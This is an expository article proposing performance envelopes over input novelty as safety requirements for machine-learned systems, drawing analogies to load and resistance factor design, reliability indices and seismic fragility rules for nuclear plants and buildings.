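# Safety requirements for learned systems written as performance envelopes over input novelty

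## What a performance envelope over input novelty is

A performance envelope over input novelty is a safety requirement that sets the highest error rate allowed for a learned system at each measured distance from its training data. A learned system is one whose designers fit its behaviour to data instead of writing it out. The allowed error rate is low for inputs that resemble the training data and higher for inputs that do not, up to a stated limit. Most safety requirements instead set a single error rate for everything inside a stated field of use. Structural engineers already use a related curve, the fragility curve, which gives the probability that a building fails at each intensity of shaking.

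### How a learned system gets its behaviour

A programmer who writes ordinary software for automatic braking decides in advance what the vehicle does at each radar reading and speed, and a reviewer can check the code against those decisions. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) uses this case to show how learned systems differ. Engineers building a learned system collect examples, such as camera images that people have labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". They choose a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. A training procedure changes those values step by step until the function's outputs match as many labels as possible, and the fitted function is the model.

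*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes a learned component as one whose training examples serve as its specification. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, proposes testing this assumption by measuring how far the model strays from a straight line between neighbouring examples. The method may not scale to large models, and it covers only the space between examples, not the space beyond them.

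To find out how well a model works, engineers run it on held-out examples and count the mistakes. Lohn observed that these examples are nearly always drawn at random from the same pool as the training examples. If test inputs and future inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the error rate in the test estimates the error rate in use, and a bigger test gives a tighter estimate. A bigger test doesn't correct for future inputs that come from a different distribution. Dietterich warns that the error can be arbitrarily large when use concentrates on a region that the training data covered poorly.

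Such a mismatch is called distribution shift, and the National Academies trace it to several causes. The training data may have gaps, as when a model trained on clear images of stop signs has to recognize them in harsh weather. Engineers may have trained the model on simulations because dangerous cases are too rare to record. The mix of cases may also change. Training lowers the average error partly by accepting more mistakes on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones, so a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital can do worse at a veterans' hospital, where cases that were rare in the training data may be common.

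### One error rate inside a stated domain

Safety engineers normally deal with this by drawing a boundary. In Dietterich's outline, they define an operational design domain, split it into scenarios, identify the hazards in each, decide what risk is socially acceptable, and then design and validate the system against that risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles, defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including limits on environment, place and time of day. A footnote gives an indicative figure for overall risk of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use another metric if they can justify it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the regulation in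 March 2026, did not change the definition or the figure.

Other rules have the same form. The pending United Nations regulation on automated driving sets a single requirement for the whole task, that performance match or exceed that of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Under the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. Industrial safety standards use integrity levels, each with one tolerable rate of dangerous failure. In Lohn's summary of IEC 61508, a standard that many industries share, these rates run from roughly one failure in ten uses at level 1 to one in ten thousand at level 4. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) translates such a rate into a limit on the model's expected error over the distribution of inputs. Nobody knows that distribution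 exactly, so engineers estimate the error from test data, which must come from a representative distribution.

An operational design domain describes roads, weather and hours, but not how much training data the engineers had for each combination of them. Fog at dusk on a motorway may be well inside the domain and still appear only a handful of times in the training data. The National Academies go further, saying that in an open world a system will encounter objects that are new to it without ever leaving its domain. They propose replacing the single error rate with separate accuracy targets for separate scenarios, with lower error where the harm would be worse. An envelope also replaces the single rate, but it sets targets by distance from the training data, so the levels are ordered and can cover cases that nobody listed as a scenario.

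The EU regulation contains one graded limit. When another road user cuts in, a driverless vehicle with seated and belted passengers must avoid the collision if the time to impact exceeds 0.48 seconds at a speed difference of 10 km/h, or 1.64 seconds at 60 km/h. But this limit varies with the physics of braking, not with how familiar the situation is to the model.

### The requirement stated formally

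A *novelty measure* gives each input a number, d, for how far it lies from the training data. One common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the input's features (the numbers the model uses to represent it internally) lie from the average features of the nearest training class, relative to the usual spread. The *performance curve*, e(d), is the error rate on inputs of novelty d. The *performance envelope*, r(d), is the highest error rate the requirement allows at that novelty. The *exposure distribution*, p(d), is how often inputs of novelty d occur in use.

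Interest in the shape of e(d) is older than the name used here. Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, defined graceful degradation as optimising the drop in performance as a model's inputs move away from its training distribution, and Lohn had proposed graded failure rates a year earlier. Dymond treats the drop as something to improve. An envelope turns it into something a system can pass or fail:

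**For every d from 0 to D, U(d) ≤ r(d).**

D is the limit of the envelope, and U(d) is the upper confidence bound on e(d). The bound is necessary because testers can't observe e(d) directly. They see only the number of mistakes in n trials, and U(d) is the highest error rate consistent with those results, usually at 95% confidence. If n independent trials produce no mistakes, U(d) at that confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. A hundred trials without a mistake therefore support only a claim that the error rate is at most about 3%.

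Testers cannot check the requirement at every d, so they group inputs into bands. The error rate of a band is an average, so a wide band can pass even if the inputs at its far edge fail. Past D the requirement includes no allowance for the system, and something else has to take over, such as a runtime monitor that detects the input and triggers a fallback. Some systems have no safe fallback, so their D has to be large enough to cover every input they could receive. Lohn's example is a car without a steering wheel, which cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger.

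The expected error in use is each level's exposure times its error, summed over all levels, Σ pᵢeᵢ. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calculates a similar sum with confidence limits. It divides the input space into small cells, estimates the chance of a misclassification in each, and weights it by how often inputs fall there in use. The upper bound is the estimated total plus a multiple of its standard deviation (about 1.64 for 95% confidence). The same method gives the total for an envelope if inputs are grouped by novelty instead of location. Cells with no data have no true label, so the method labels them by a majority vote of the model's own predictions, assuming that the model is more accurate than random guessing. An envelope total would also depend on this assumption, and the far levels are likely to be full of such cells.

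### Novelty of what, and distance from what

Novelty can belong to one input or to a batch. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) treats these as separate detection tasks, one on single samples and one on windows of a data stream. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines the batch task as deciding whether a window of k inputs comes from a different distribution than the training data, and looks for the smallest k that is enough to decide. A batch can be novel even when each input in it is familiar. If the training data included many night scenes, a hundred night-time photographs in a row are each familiar, but together they are very unlike the training mix. A requirement must specify which kind of novelty it uses, because e(d) is the error rate among inputs that score d for single-input novelty, and the error rate within a batch that scores d for batch novelty.

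An input can be difficult without being novel. A photograph that could show a cat or a dog is hard even if the training data is full of such photographs. Many novelty detectors nonetheless rely on the model's uncertainty, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this fails: a model can be unsure about a familiar input and confident about a strange one, as when a classifier of cats and dogs confidently labels an aeroplane. Detectors that use distances between features can also fail. The paper describes a network that was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because training had not required features that tell dogs from cats. An envelope built on that measure would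 treat many of the dogs as familiar inputs, for which the allowed error is smallest. The National Academies' view is that engineers cannot rule out the underlying problem before deployment. A novelty detector is valid only if the training data varied in every important way that new inputs will vary.

Inputs that seem new are not always hard for a model. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports over 700 tests in which models predicted properties of materials after training without, for example, a given chemical element or crystal symmetry. When one element at a time was left out, one model explained more than 95% of the variation in formation energy in 85% of the tests. Most of the held-out materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. Predictions were poor where the test materials lay mainly outside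 those regions. This is fairly encouraging for envelopes, because distance in the models' representation of the materials went with error, even though containing an element absent from training was a bad measure of distance.

Vision researchers often blur a clean photograph or add noise to it in graded steps, then plot accuracy against the step. The horizontal axis of such a plot is distance from the original photograph, which matches distance from the training data only if the training images were clean. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that web-scale collections already contain plenty of blur and compression. They used a statistical distance between the features of whole image sets, and found that a standard set of corrupted photographs lay about 40 from LAION, a large web collection, while a new set of artificial distortions such as mosaics and glitches lay about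 70 away. A heavily blurred image can therefore be far from its original and close to the training data. The researchers also took current models' low scores on the new images as a sign that the images really were new. That is a reasonable rough check for a benchmark, but an envelope cannot define novelty this way, because error would then rise with distance by construction.

### A worked example

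Suppose testers sort a system's inputs into three levels of novelty, with the following illustrative figures. The last column gives the number of independent trials without a mistake that would establish each limit at 95% confidence.

| Level | Share of use | Allowed error | Contribution to total | Share of total | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 98% | 0.0001 | 0.000098 | 45% | 29,956 |
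| Near | 1.9% | 0.001 | 0.000019 | 9% | 2,995 |
| Far | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.000100 | 46% | 29 |
| All | 100% | | 0.000217 | 100% | |

A system exactly at its limits makes about 22 mistakes per 100,000 inputs. Only 100 of those inputs are far, but they account for ten of the mistakes.

Testing the loose limit on far inputs takes only 29 independent far inputs, if testers can find them. A random sample of 31,000 inputs from use would contain enough familiar and far inputs but only about 590 near ones, which could support an error rate of 0.5%, five times what the envelope allows. Random sampling would need about 158,000 inputs to cover all three levels, while collecting inputs separately for each level would take about 33,000. Either way, the system has to be much better than its limits to be likely to pass, because a system exactly at a limit would get through that level's test without a mistake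 only about one time in twenty.

If the requirement were only a limit of 0.00022 on the average error rate, with no envelope, a system could pass with twice the error rate on far inputs that the envelope allows. For example, a system that errs on one in 100,000 familiar and near inputs and on one in five far inputs has an average error rate of 0.00021. If far inputs were ten times rarer, a system could fail on every one of them and add only 0.0001 to its average.

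Keeping only the envelope fails in a different way. If far inputs rise from 0.1% to 1% of use, replacing familiar ones, the unchanged system still passes at every level. But its total error climbs to about 0.0011 per input, five times the earlier figure, and far inputs now cause nine in ten mistakes. The envelope therefore needs to be paired with a limit on total error and the exposure distribution that limit assumes. The training set is a poor source for that distribution because, as Zhao and colleagues note, engineers usually balance training data across categories so that the model does well on each one, whatever the proportions in use.

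## Building codes that set load and resistance factors

A building's safety depends on both its strength and the loads it will bear, so structural engineers have long had to combine a tolerated chance of failure with an estimate of exposure. Until the 1960s, their codes covered strength and loads with a single safety factor. Modern codes use one factor for strength and a separate one for each kind of load, with values that keep the calculated chance of failure near a target.

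In the United States this approach goes back largely to the summer of 1979, when Bruce Ellingwood of the National Bureau of Standards, a federal research agency, brought in three other specialists in structural safety: Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell. Steel, concrete and timber each had their own rule-writing groups, and each group might have developed its own load rules. Most buildings mix materials, so incompatible rules would have caused trouble for designers. In the Bureau's *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (1980), the four researchers proposed one set of load factors for all materials, to be used in A58, the national standard for the loads that buildings must carry. The 1982 edition of A58 adopted the factors, and they stayed essentially unchanged through the 1998 edition, by then called ASCE 7, according to *Probability-Based Load Criteria for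 Structural Design*, Ellingwood's retrospective for NIST, the Bureau's successor.

### One safety factor

Under the older method, allowable stress design, an engineer calculated the stress that ordinary loads would cause in each part of a structure and kept it below a fixed fraction of the stress at which the material fails. For many steel beams the limit was 0.66 of the yield stress, the point at which steel starts to deform permanently. A limit of 0.60 gives a safety factor of 5/3. Ellingwood, writing for NIST, describes 5/3 as a value judgement that the standard's writers made from experience, without knowing what risk of failure it implied. Such judgements work well while technology changes slowly and engineers can learn from their mistakes. But investigators of disasters in the late 1960s and 1970s, including the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, found deficiencies in the codes of the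 time.

A single safety factor doesn't make every building equally safe. The National Bureau of Standards compares two concrete roofs designed for the same snow load and the same allowable stress. One is a heavy slab on beams and the other a much lighter folded plate. Most of the heavy roof's load is its own weight, which engineers can calculate far more precisely than they can predict snow. An exceptional winter therefore raises its total load by a smaller proportion, so it is less likely to fail than the lighter roof, although both have the same safety factor.

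A single safety factor can also be unsafe when one load offsets another. Suppose a tower's weight compresses its base by 400 pounds per square inch, while the design wind puts the windward side in tension by 500, leaving a net tension of 100. If the material can withstand a tension of 200, the tower has a safety factor of 2. But a wind load only 20% larger would raise the wind's tension to 600 and the net tension to 200, the material's limit. The factor of 2 therefore leaves a margin of only 20% on the wind load, which is hard to predict. Engineers have blamed this effect for the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

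### Separate factors for loads and strength

Load and resistance factor design replaces the single factor with this check:

**φRₙ ≥ Σ γᵢQₙᵢ**

Rₙ is the nominal strength of a part, which the engineer calculates from formulas in the code. Each Qₙᵢ is the force or bending that one nominal load produces in that part. The resistance factor φ is less than 1 and allows for weak material, inaccurate dimensions and errors in the strength formula. The load factors γᵢ are usually greater than 1 and allow for loads above their nominal values.

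*Load and Resistance Factor Design* (Galambos, 1981) explains why several factors work better than one. Beam theory is more accurate than column theory, so the draft steel rules gave beams a resistance factor (φ) of 0.85 and most columns 0.75 or less. Dead load, the weight of the structure and whatever is fixed to it, gets a factor of 1.2. Live load, which comes from people and furniture, is harder to predict and gets 1.6.

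His worked example is a floor beam that carries a dead load of 1,840 pounds per foot and a live load of 960. The engineer multiplies these by 1.2 and 1.6 and adds the results to get 3,744 pounds per foot. With φ at 0.85, the beam needs a section modulus (a measure of its resistance to bending) of 99 cubic inches, and a standard shape with 101 is available. The engineer doesn't have to calculate a probability at any step. The chosen beam weighs 50 pounds per foot, compared with 62 under allowable stress design. The saving isn't due entirely to the separate factors, because another method in the 1978 steel specification, with a single load factor of 1.7, led to the same lighter beam.

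For the tower, the new rules include a check that multiplies the dead load, which counteracts the wind, by 0.9 and the wind load by 1.3. The weight then contributes 360 pounds per square inch of compression and the wind 650 of tension, so the net tension is 290. The material can take only 200, so the tower fails this check, although it had previously passed with a safety factor of 2.

Codes with several factors already existed. American concrete rules required 0.9 times the nominal strength to be at least 1.4 times the dead load plus 1.7 times the live load. These values came largely from judgement, whereas the 1980 study derived its factors from a calculated chance of failure.

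### The reliability index

The calculation starts from a limit state, a condition in which a structure or one of its parts stops being fit for its purpose. Some limit states involve collapse or loss of strength, and others, such as excessive floor vibration, only impair use. The 1980 factors cover only loss of strength and stability. Even in these cases, "failure" means that a part has passed its limit, and the building may well remain standing.

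Let R be the resistance of a part and Q the effect of the loads on it, in the same units. Neither is known exactly, so engineers treat both as random variables. The part fails when Q exceeds R. If f_Q is the probability density of the load effect and F_R(x) is the probability that the resistance is below x, the probability of failure is the integral of F_R(x)·f_Q(x) over all x. The integral weights the chance that the part is too weak for each load by the likelihood of that load. The expected error of a learned system is the same kind of sum, taken over novelty instead of load.

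Engineers seldom know these distributions well enough to trust the integral, particularly in the tails, where failures occur. They usually have better estimates of averages and spreads. The reliability index β uses only those. If R and Q are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, then

**β = ln(mean R / mean Q) / √(V_R² + V_Q²)**

V_R and V_Q are coefficients of variation, each a standard deviation divided by its mean. The numerator measures the margin between average strength and average load, and the denominator measures the uncertainty in that margin. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The approximation holds while both coefficients are below about 0.30.

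Suppose a beam is on average twice as strong as its load requires, with coefficients of variation of 0.13 for strength and 0.20 for load. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and the square root of 0.13² + 0.20² is 0.239. Dividing the first by the second gives a β of about 2.9 and a failure probability of about 0.002. The table repeats the calculation for a more predictable load and a less predictable one.

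| Variation in load (V_Q) | β if strength averages twice the load | Failure probability | Ratio of strength to load needed for β = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.2 | 0.00001 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 2.9 | 0.002 | 2.0 |
| 0.30 | 2.1 | 0.02 | 2.6 |

The same resistance-to-load ratio of 2 can correspond to failure probabilities that differ by a factor of more than a thousand. To keep the probability constant, the ratio has to increase with the uncertainty of the load, so live load needs a larger factor than dead load.

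Galambos applied the formula to his floor beam and found a β of 5.6 for the heavier beam from allowable stress design and 3.5 for the lighter one. As a rough guide, each additional unit of β makes failure ten times less likely.

### The Hasofer-Lind distance

The lognormal formula has only two variables, but a real limit state may depend on the yield stress, several dimensions and several loads. Early methods approximated such a limit state as linear around the mean of every variable, so the result depended on how the engineer wrote the equation. In an example from the National Bureau of Standards, a steel beam has a β of 3.97 if the engineer compares bending moments and 4.28 if he or she compares stresses. The two comparisons are physically equivalent, but the implied failure probabilities differ by a factor of almost four.

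Hasofer and Lind's *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974) removed this ambiguity by defining the index β geometrically. The engineer first standardises each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This puts the structure's average state at the origin and makes one unit in any direction equal to one standard deviation. The combinations of values at which the structure just fails form a surface, and β is the shortest distance from the origin to that surface. Rewriting the failure equation in an equivalent form doesn't move the surface, so β stays the same.

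In a simple example, a part's strength is normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 3, and its load is normally distributed with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 4. The failure surface is the line on which strength equals load. When both variables are measured in standard deviations from their means, the point on this line closest to the origin is where strength and load are both 34.6. Strength is then 1.8 standard deviations below its mean and load is 2.4 above. The distance from the origin is β = √(1.8² + 2.4²) = 3.

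The factors also come from this closest point. Dividing 34.6 by the average strength gives 0.87, and dividing it by the average load gives 1.38. For these standard deviations, a part has a β of at least 3 if 0.87 times its average strength is at least 1.38 times the average load. Real codes make the same comparison with nominal values instead of averages.

The distance converts exactly to a probability only if the variables are normal and the surface is flat. The 1980 study replaced other distributions with normal ones that matched them at the closest point. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, note that the method can lose accuracy if the surface curves strongly or has several closest points.

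The Hasofer-Lind index, like the Mahalanobis distance, counts standard deviations from an average. But it gives the distance to the nearest failure, not to a particular input as a novelty measure does. It more closely resembles machine learning measures of the smallest input shift that would push a model's accuracy below a limit.

### Calibration to accepted practice

This mathematics doesn't determine how large β should be. The four researchers assumed that buildings designed under the codes of the time were, on the whole, safe enough, and calculated the β those codes already implied, rather than try to work out an acceptable risk from first principles.

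The National Bureau of Standards reports that the reliability index β ranged from 1.5 for some metal parts in tension to more than 7 for certain masonry walls. A brick wall had a β of 7.4 when built under inspection and 4.7 without it. Typical steel beams under earthquake loads had a β of about 2.0 in Boston and 1.5 in Los Angeles. But for the most common combinations of load, many beams and columns fell between 2.5 and 3.0, and engineers generally agreed that those designs were satisfactory. The researchers chose their targets from these results. The probabilities in the table below are Φ(−β) for a period of 50 years.

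| Loads acting together | Target β | Implied failure probability | Factor on the main variable load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead and live, or dead and snow | 3.0 | 0.001 | 1.6 |
| Dead, live and wind | 2.5 | 0.006 | 1.3 |
| Dead, live and earthquake | 1.75 | 0.04 | 1.5 |

How cautious a rule is depends on both the load factor and the nominal load it multiplies. The nominal wind load, for instance, was already higher than the average 50-year maximum.

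The last step was to fit the factors to the targets. For each combination of material and loads, the researchers calculated the strength that would give exactly the target β. They then chose the single set of factors whose required strengths came closest to those values, by minimising a weighted sum of squared differences. The weights were their best estimates of how often each situation occurs, based on little data. They also adjusted some factors to suit the people who would use the rules. The best factor for dead load was about 1.1, but they doubted that the profession would accept such a low number and set it at 1.2. They gave live load and snow the same factor for simplicity. They considered using the wind factor of 1.3 for earthquakes as well, but decided against it because earthquake loads were much more variable.

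The new factors made safety more even. In representative cases, the β of steel beams had ranged from 2.1 under wind load to 3.1 under live load. With the new factors and a φ of 0.85, β ranged from 2.5 to 3.0 in a similar set of cases.

These targets look rather like a performance envelope, with a looser limit for rarer and less predictable demands. The implied failure probability for earthquakes is 30 times that for ordinary loads. The researchers found this difference in existing practice and kept it, but they didn't set out to tolerate more risk from earthquakes. They suggested that the difference might be only apparent, because the calculations ignored how cladding and neighbouring members share wind and earthquake loads. They also listed options for the profession, including justifying the lower values or raising them, but declined to choose. The 1980 targets are therefore good evidence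 that engineers can work with graded limits, though they give little support for any particular grading.

The targets also differ from an envelope because each one limits the total chance of failure over 50 years, from mild and severe loads together. A building could meet its target despite a high chance of failure in a very severe earthquake, as long as such earthquakes were rare enough. Some later rules for nuclear plants and buildings limit the chance of failure at stated levels of shaking, which is closer to an envelope.

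Even after calibration, a code that applies the same factor to different loads can hide large differences in safety. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) tested the European design standards on 810 design cases. Under the simplest of three permitted rules, which applies a factor of 1.5 to wind, snow and live load alike, the average β was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8. Individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which implies failure probabilities that differ by a factor of more than two thousand. Fitting separate factors (1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow, 1.60 for live load and a lower one for permanent load) reduced the standard deviation of β from 0.46 to 0.24.

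### Why engineers call the probabilities notional

A β of 3 corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.001. The National Bureau of Standards calls such probabilities "notional" and recommends using them, at best, to compare designs. They don't predict how many parts will actually fail, partly because data are scarce. The researchers sometimes had to choose a distribution on physical grounds or by intuition, and small changes in its tail can greatly change a small probability.

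European results depend heavily on such choices. Köhler and colleagues found average reliability indices of 3.74, 3.51 and 3.48 under the three permitted rules, the last two well below the target of 3.8. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports averages generally above the target, though with a large scatter and some designs falling short. The same uncertainty makes it hard to compare countries. Over 50 years, the European target of 3.8 implies a failure probability roughly a nineteenth of that for the American 3.0, but the two rest on different assumptions about loads and materials, so the gap is not a measured difference in how often buildings fail.

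The larger omission is gross human error. Galambos writes that actual structural failures result from errors and omissions, while the index covers only natural statistical variation. The distribution of steel strengths doesn't account for a misplaced decimal point or a missing bolt, and a higher load factor is a poor defence against such errors. Engineers rely on other controls to catch them, such as checking and inspection. *Target Reliability*, by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), likewise applies its values to structures as designed, not as built, and excludes failures from human error or ignorance.

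Structural engineers also face a form of distribution shift. They estimate snow, wind and flood loads from historical records, assuming that the climate is stable. JCSS's *Consensus Statement* (2025) says this approach has given design codes a reliable basis so far, but only under that assumption. If the climate changes, a reliability index β calculated from old records no longer reflects a structure's current exposure.

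Calibration is still useful because engineers calculate β the same way for the target and the new design. If the assumed distributions make every β half a unit too high, the target is also half a unit too high, and the comparison still works. The errors cancel only to the extent that the new design resembles the old ones. A new material or unfamiliar type of structure may have different errors and no record of accepted designs to calibrate against, a difficulty AI systems share.

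### How badly a structure fails

The reliability index also treats all failures alike, so a beam that slightly exceeds its limit counts the same as one that exceeds it enormously. Leblouba, Barakat and Awad (2025) argue in *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design* that this can conceal serious risks. They propose measuring the expected failure deficit, which is the average amount by which the load exceeds the strength when a failure occurs. An error rate for a learned system has the same limitation as the index, since it counts a harmless mistake and a fatal one equally.

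Two simulated systems each had a failure probability of about 0.01 and a reliability index β of about 2.33. In one of them, the load occasionally came from a much more extreme distribution. Its failures were about twice as severe as the other system's, with an average deficit of 2.08 compared with 1.01.

To put this on a familiar scale, they divide the deficit by the standard deviation of the margin between strength and load. They then ask which normal distribution would have the same result. Its reliability index is the severity-aware index, β_S, which solves

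**n(β_S) / Φ(−β_S) − β_S = deficit / standard deviation of the margin**

where n is the standard normal density. If the margin is itself normal, β_S equals β. The left side can't exceed about 0.80, so for larger deficits β_S doesn't exist, and the researchers treat that as a warning of extreme severity. In their most realistic example, a structural member that occasionally meets a very large live load has a reassuring β of 3.74 but a β_S of only 1.28.

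The case for looking at severity is sound, but the new index is easy to misread. It depends only on the depth of failure, so it can't replace β. Another of the simulated systems fails 6% of the time and still has a β_S of 2.72, because its failures are shallow. In the structural member example, the definition of failure also multiplies the loads by 1.2 and 1.6, so a "failure" means that the member has used up the code's safety margin, which can happen well before the actual load exceeds its strength.

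Existing codes partly account for severity by requiring a higher β where failure would be worse. The National Bureau of Standards gives the example, for concrete, of a β of 3.0 for parts that bend visibly before they break and 3.5 for parts that break with little warning. In the draft steel rules that Galambos describes, connections have a β of about 4.0, compared with 3.0 for the members they join. Leblouba and colleagues object that such adjustments make failure rarer but no less damaging, and recommend checking β first and then the deficit.

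## Nuclear and building rules that limit failure at two earthquake levels

The closest precedents for a performance envelope are two earthquake rules from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE). ASCE/SEI 43-19, for nuclear facilities, sets a target failure probability of at most 1% in the design earthquake and at most 10% in shaking 1.5 times as strong. ASCE/SEI 7-22, for buildings in general, sets a target of a 10% chance of collapse in the "maximum considered" earthquake, and a smaller chance for hospitals and other critical buildings.

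### Fragility curves and hazard curves

A fragility curve plots the probability of failure against the strength of shaking, which engineers often measure by peak ground acceleration, in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. They usually assume that a structure's capacity, meaning the shaking at which it fails, has a lognormal distribution:

**F(a) = Φ(ln(a/m) / s)**

F(a) is the probability of failure at shaking a, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The median capacity m is the shaking at which the structure has an even chance of failing. The spread s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of capacity. A small s makes the curve steep, so a structure that almost certainly survives one level of shaking will almost certainly fail at a slightly higher one. Earthquake engineers write the spread as β, but we use s because β also denotes the reliability index.

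In *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates two sources of spread in a plant's earthquake capacity. One is randomness, because two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can shake a structure differently. The other is uncertainty about materials, soil and methods of analysis. In the agency's example, a plant has a median capacity of 0.7 g, a randomness of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.4. The combined spread is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

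Because of the uncertainty, engineers have a family of possible fragility curves for the plant instead of one, and they measure its margin on a conservative curve from that family. This "high confidence of low probability of failure" capacity is the level of shaking at which they are 95% confident that the chance of failure is no more than 5%. For the example plant it is about 0.22 g, nearly the same as the 1% point on the average curve. The upper confidence bound U(d) in a performance envelope has the same purpose.

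A hazard curve gives the yearly frequency with which shaking at a site exceeds each strength. It plays the same role as the exposure distribution for a learned system. The curve is hard to estimate, and the IAEA reports that the 5% and 95% bounds on these frequencies commonly differ by a factor of 10 to 100. This is partly because seismologists use records covering hundreds of years to estimate shaking that recurs once in tens of thousands of years.

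Engineers combine the two curves into a yearly failure frequency. They divide the range of shaking into narrow bands, multiply each band's yearly frequency by the probability of failure in that band, and add the results. This is the sum Σ pᵢeᵢ again, with shaking in place of novelty.

### A formula for the yearly failure frequency

In 1994 Kennedy and Short found a formula that replaces this sum. Talaat and Coman (2025), in *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Design Using Seismic Margins*, use it to choose design earthquakes. It treats the hazard curve as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so that H(a) = K·a^(−k). The constant K sets the height of the line. The slope k equals 1/log₁₀(A_R), where A_R is the factor by which shaking grows as it becomes ten times rarer, typically between 2 and 4. The yearly failure frequency is then

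**λ = K·m^(−k)·e^((ks)²/2)**

The first part, K·m^(−k), is how often shaking exceeds the median capacity. The exponential increases this rate to account for the spread in capacity. A structure weaker than the median can fail in much more frequent earthquakes, and this raises the average failure rate by more than an equally likely excess of strength lowers it.

The IAEA gives the example of a plant designed for shaking of 0.3 g, a level exceeded at its site once in 10,000 years on average. The plant has a 1% chance of failure at 0.5 g and a spread of 0.3, so its median capacity is 0.5 × e^(2.33 × 0.3), or about 1.01 g. With A_R at 2.8, k is 2.24. Shaking exceeds the median capacity roughly 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, and the exponential is about 1.25. Their product is the failure rate, which the IAEA puts at 8.33 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or one failure in 120,000 years. This meets the goal of 10⁻⁵. Adding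 up the bands directly gave almost the same rate, 8.38 × 10⁻⁶.

This precision is misleading, because λ is proportional to K. If strong earthquakes are ten times as frequent as seismologists think, the plant will fail ten times as often, even though its fragility curve is just as accurate as before. Talaat and Coman also point out that new reactors are so robust that their calculated failure frequency depends largely on extremely rare shaking. Engineers know little about such earthquakes or how the plant would respond to them. That is a good reason to limit failure at stated levels of shaking as well as in total.

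### Two limits for nuclear structures

ASCE 43 has four design categories, and the target probability of failure per year falls from 4 × 10⁻⁴ for category 2 to 10⁻⁵ for category 5 (Chokshi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020, *A Proposed Alternative Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Framework for Seismic Safety*). Engineers also choose what counts as failure. Under limit state A, a component fails only if it distorts so much that it is close to collapse, while under limit state D it must stay essentially elastic and return to its original shape. A squat concrete wall held to limit state A needs to resist only half the force of one held to limit state D.

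To find the design earthquake, an engineer looks up the shaking whose yearly frequency equals the target and multiplies it by a scale factor that depends on the slope of the hazard curve. If the target is 10⁻⁵, the component's spread is 0.4 and A_R is 3, the factor is about 0.47, and the site exceeds the design earthquake about once in 20,000 years. A component with a 1% chance of failing at that level has a yearly failure frequency of 10⁻⁵.

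Limiting the chance of failure in the design earthquake alone would not control the chance of failure in stronger shaking. The components in the table have different spreads in capacity, but each has exactly a 1% chance of failure in the design earthquake. Capacities are given as multiples of the design earthquake.

| Spread (s) | Median capacity | Failure probability at 1.5 times the design earthquake | Median capacity needed to meet both limits |
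|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 5% | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 9.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 16% | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 38% | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 96% | 1.7 |

With a spread of 0.4, the component also meets the 10% limit, but with a spread of 0.3 it needs a median capacity about 10% higher to do so. Talaat and Coman put the crossover at 0.39. The 1% limit sets the required strength above that spread, and the 10% limit sets it below.

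The less variable component is the more dangerous one because the comparison gives both components the same 1% point. To have only a 1% chance of failure in the design earthquake, a highly variable component needs a median capacity far above that level, and the extra strength helps in worse earthquakes. If two components have the same median capacity, the more variable one fails more often. The IAEA therefore warns against concluding that greater uncertainty makes a plant safer.

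Neither limit applies to shaking beyond 1.5 times the design earthquake, where most failures would occur. Such shaking accounts for about 88% of the yearly failure frequency of the component with a spread of 0.4 and an A_R of 3. *Improved Estimation of Collapse Risk for Structures in Seismic Regions* (Eads, Miranda and colleagues, 2012) uses this kind of breakdown to identify which intensities contribute most to a building's risk of collapse. The IAEA attributes at least half of a typical plant's failure frequency to the range between its 1% and 10% points, but the formula gives only about 7% for that range in the agency's own example plant. The yearly target does account for extreme shaking, but only by assuming that the lognormal curve still holds at levels nobody has checked.

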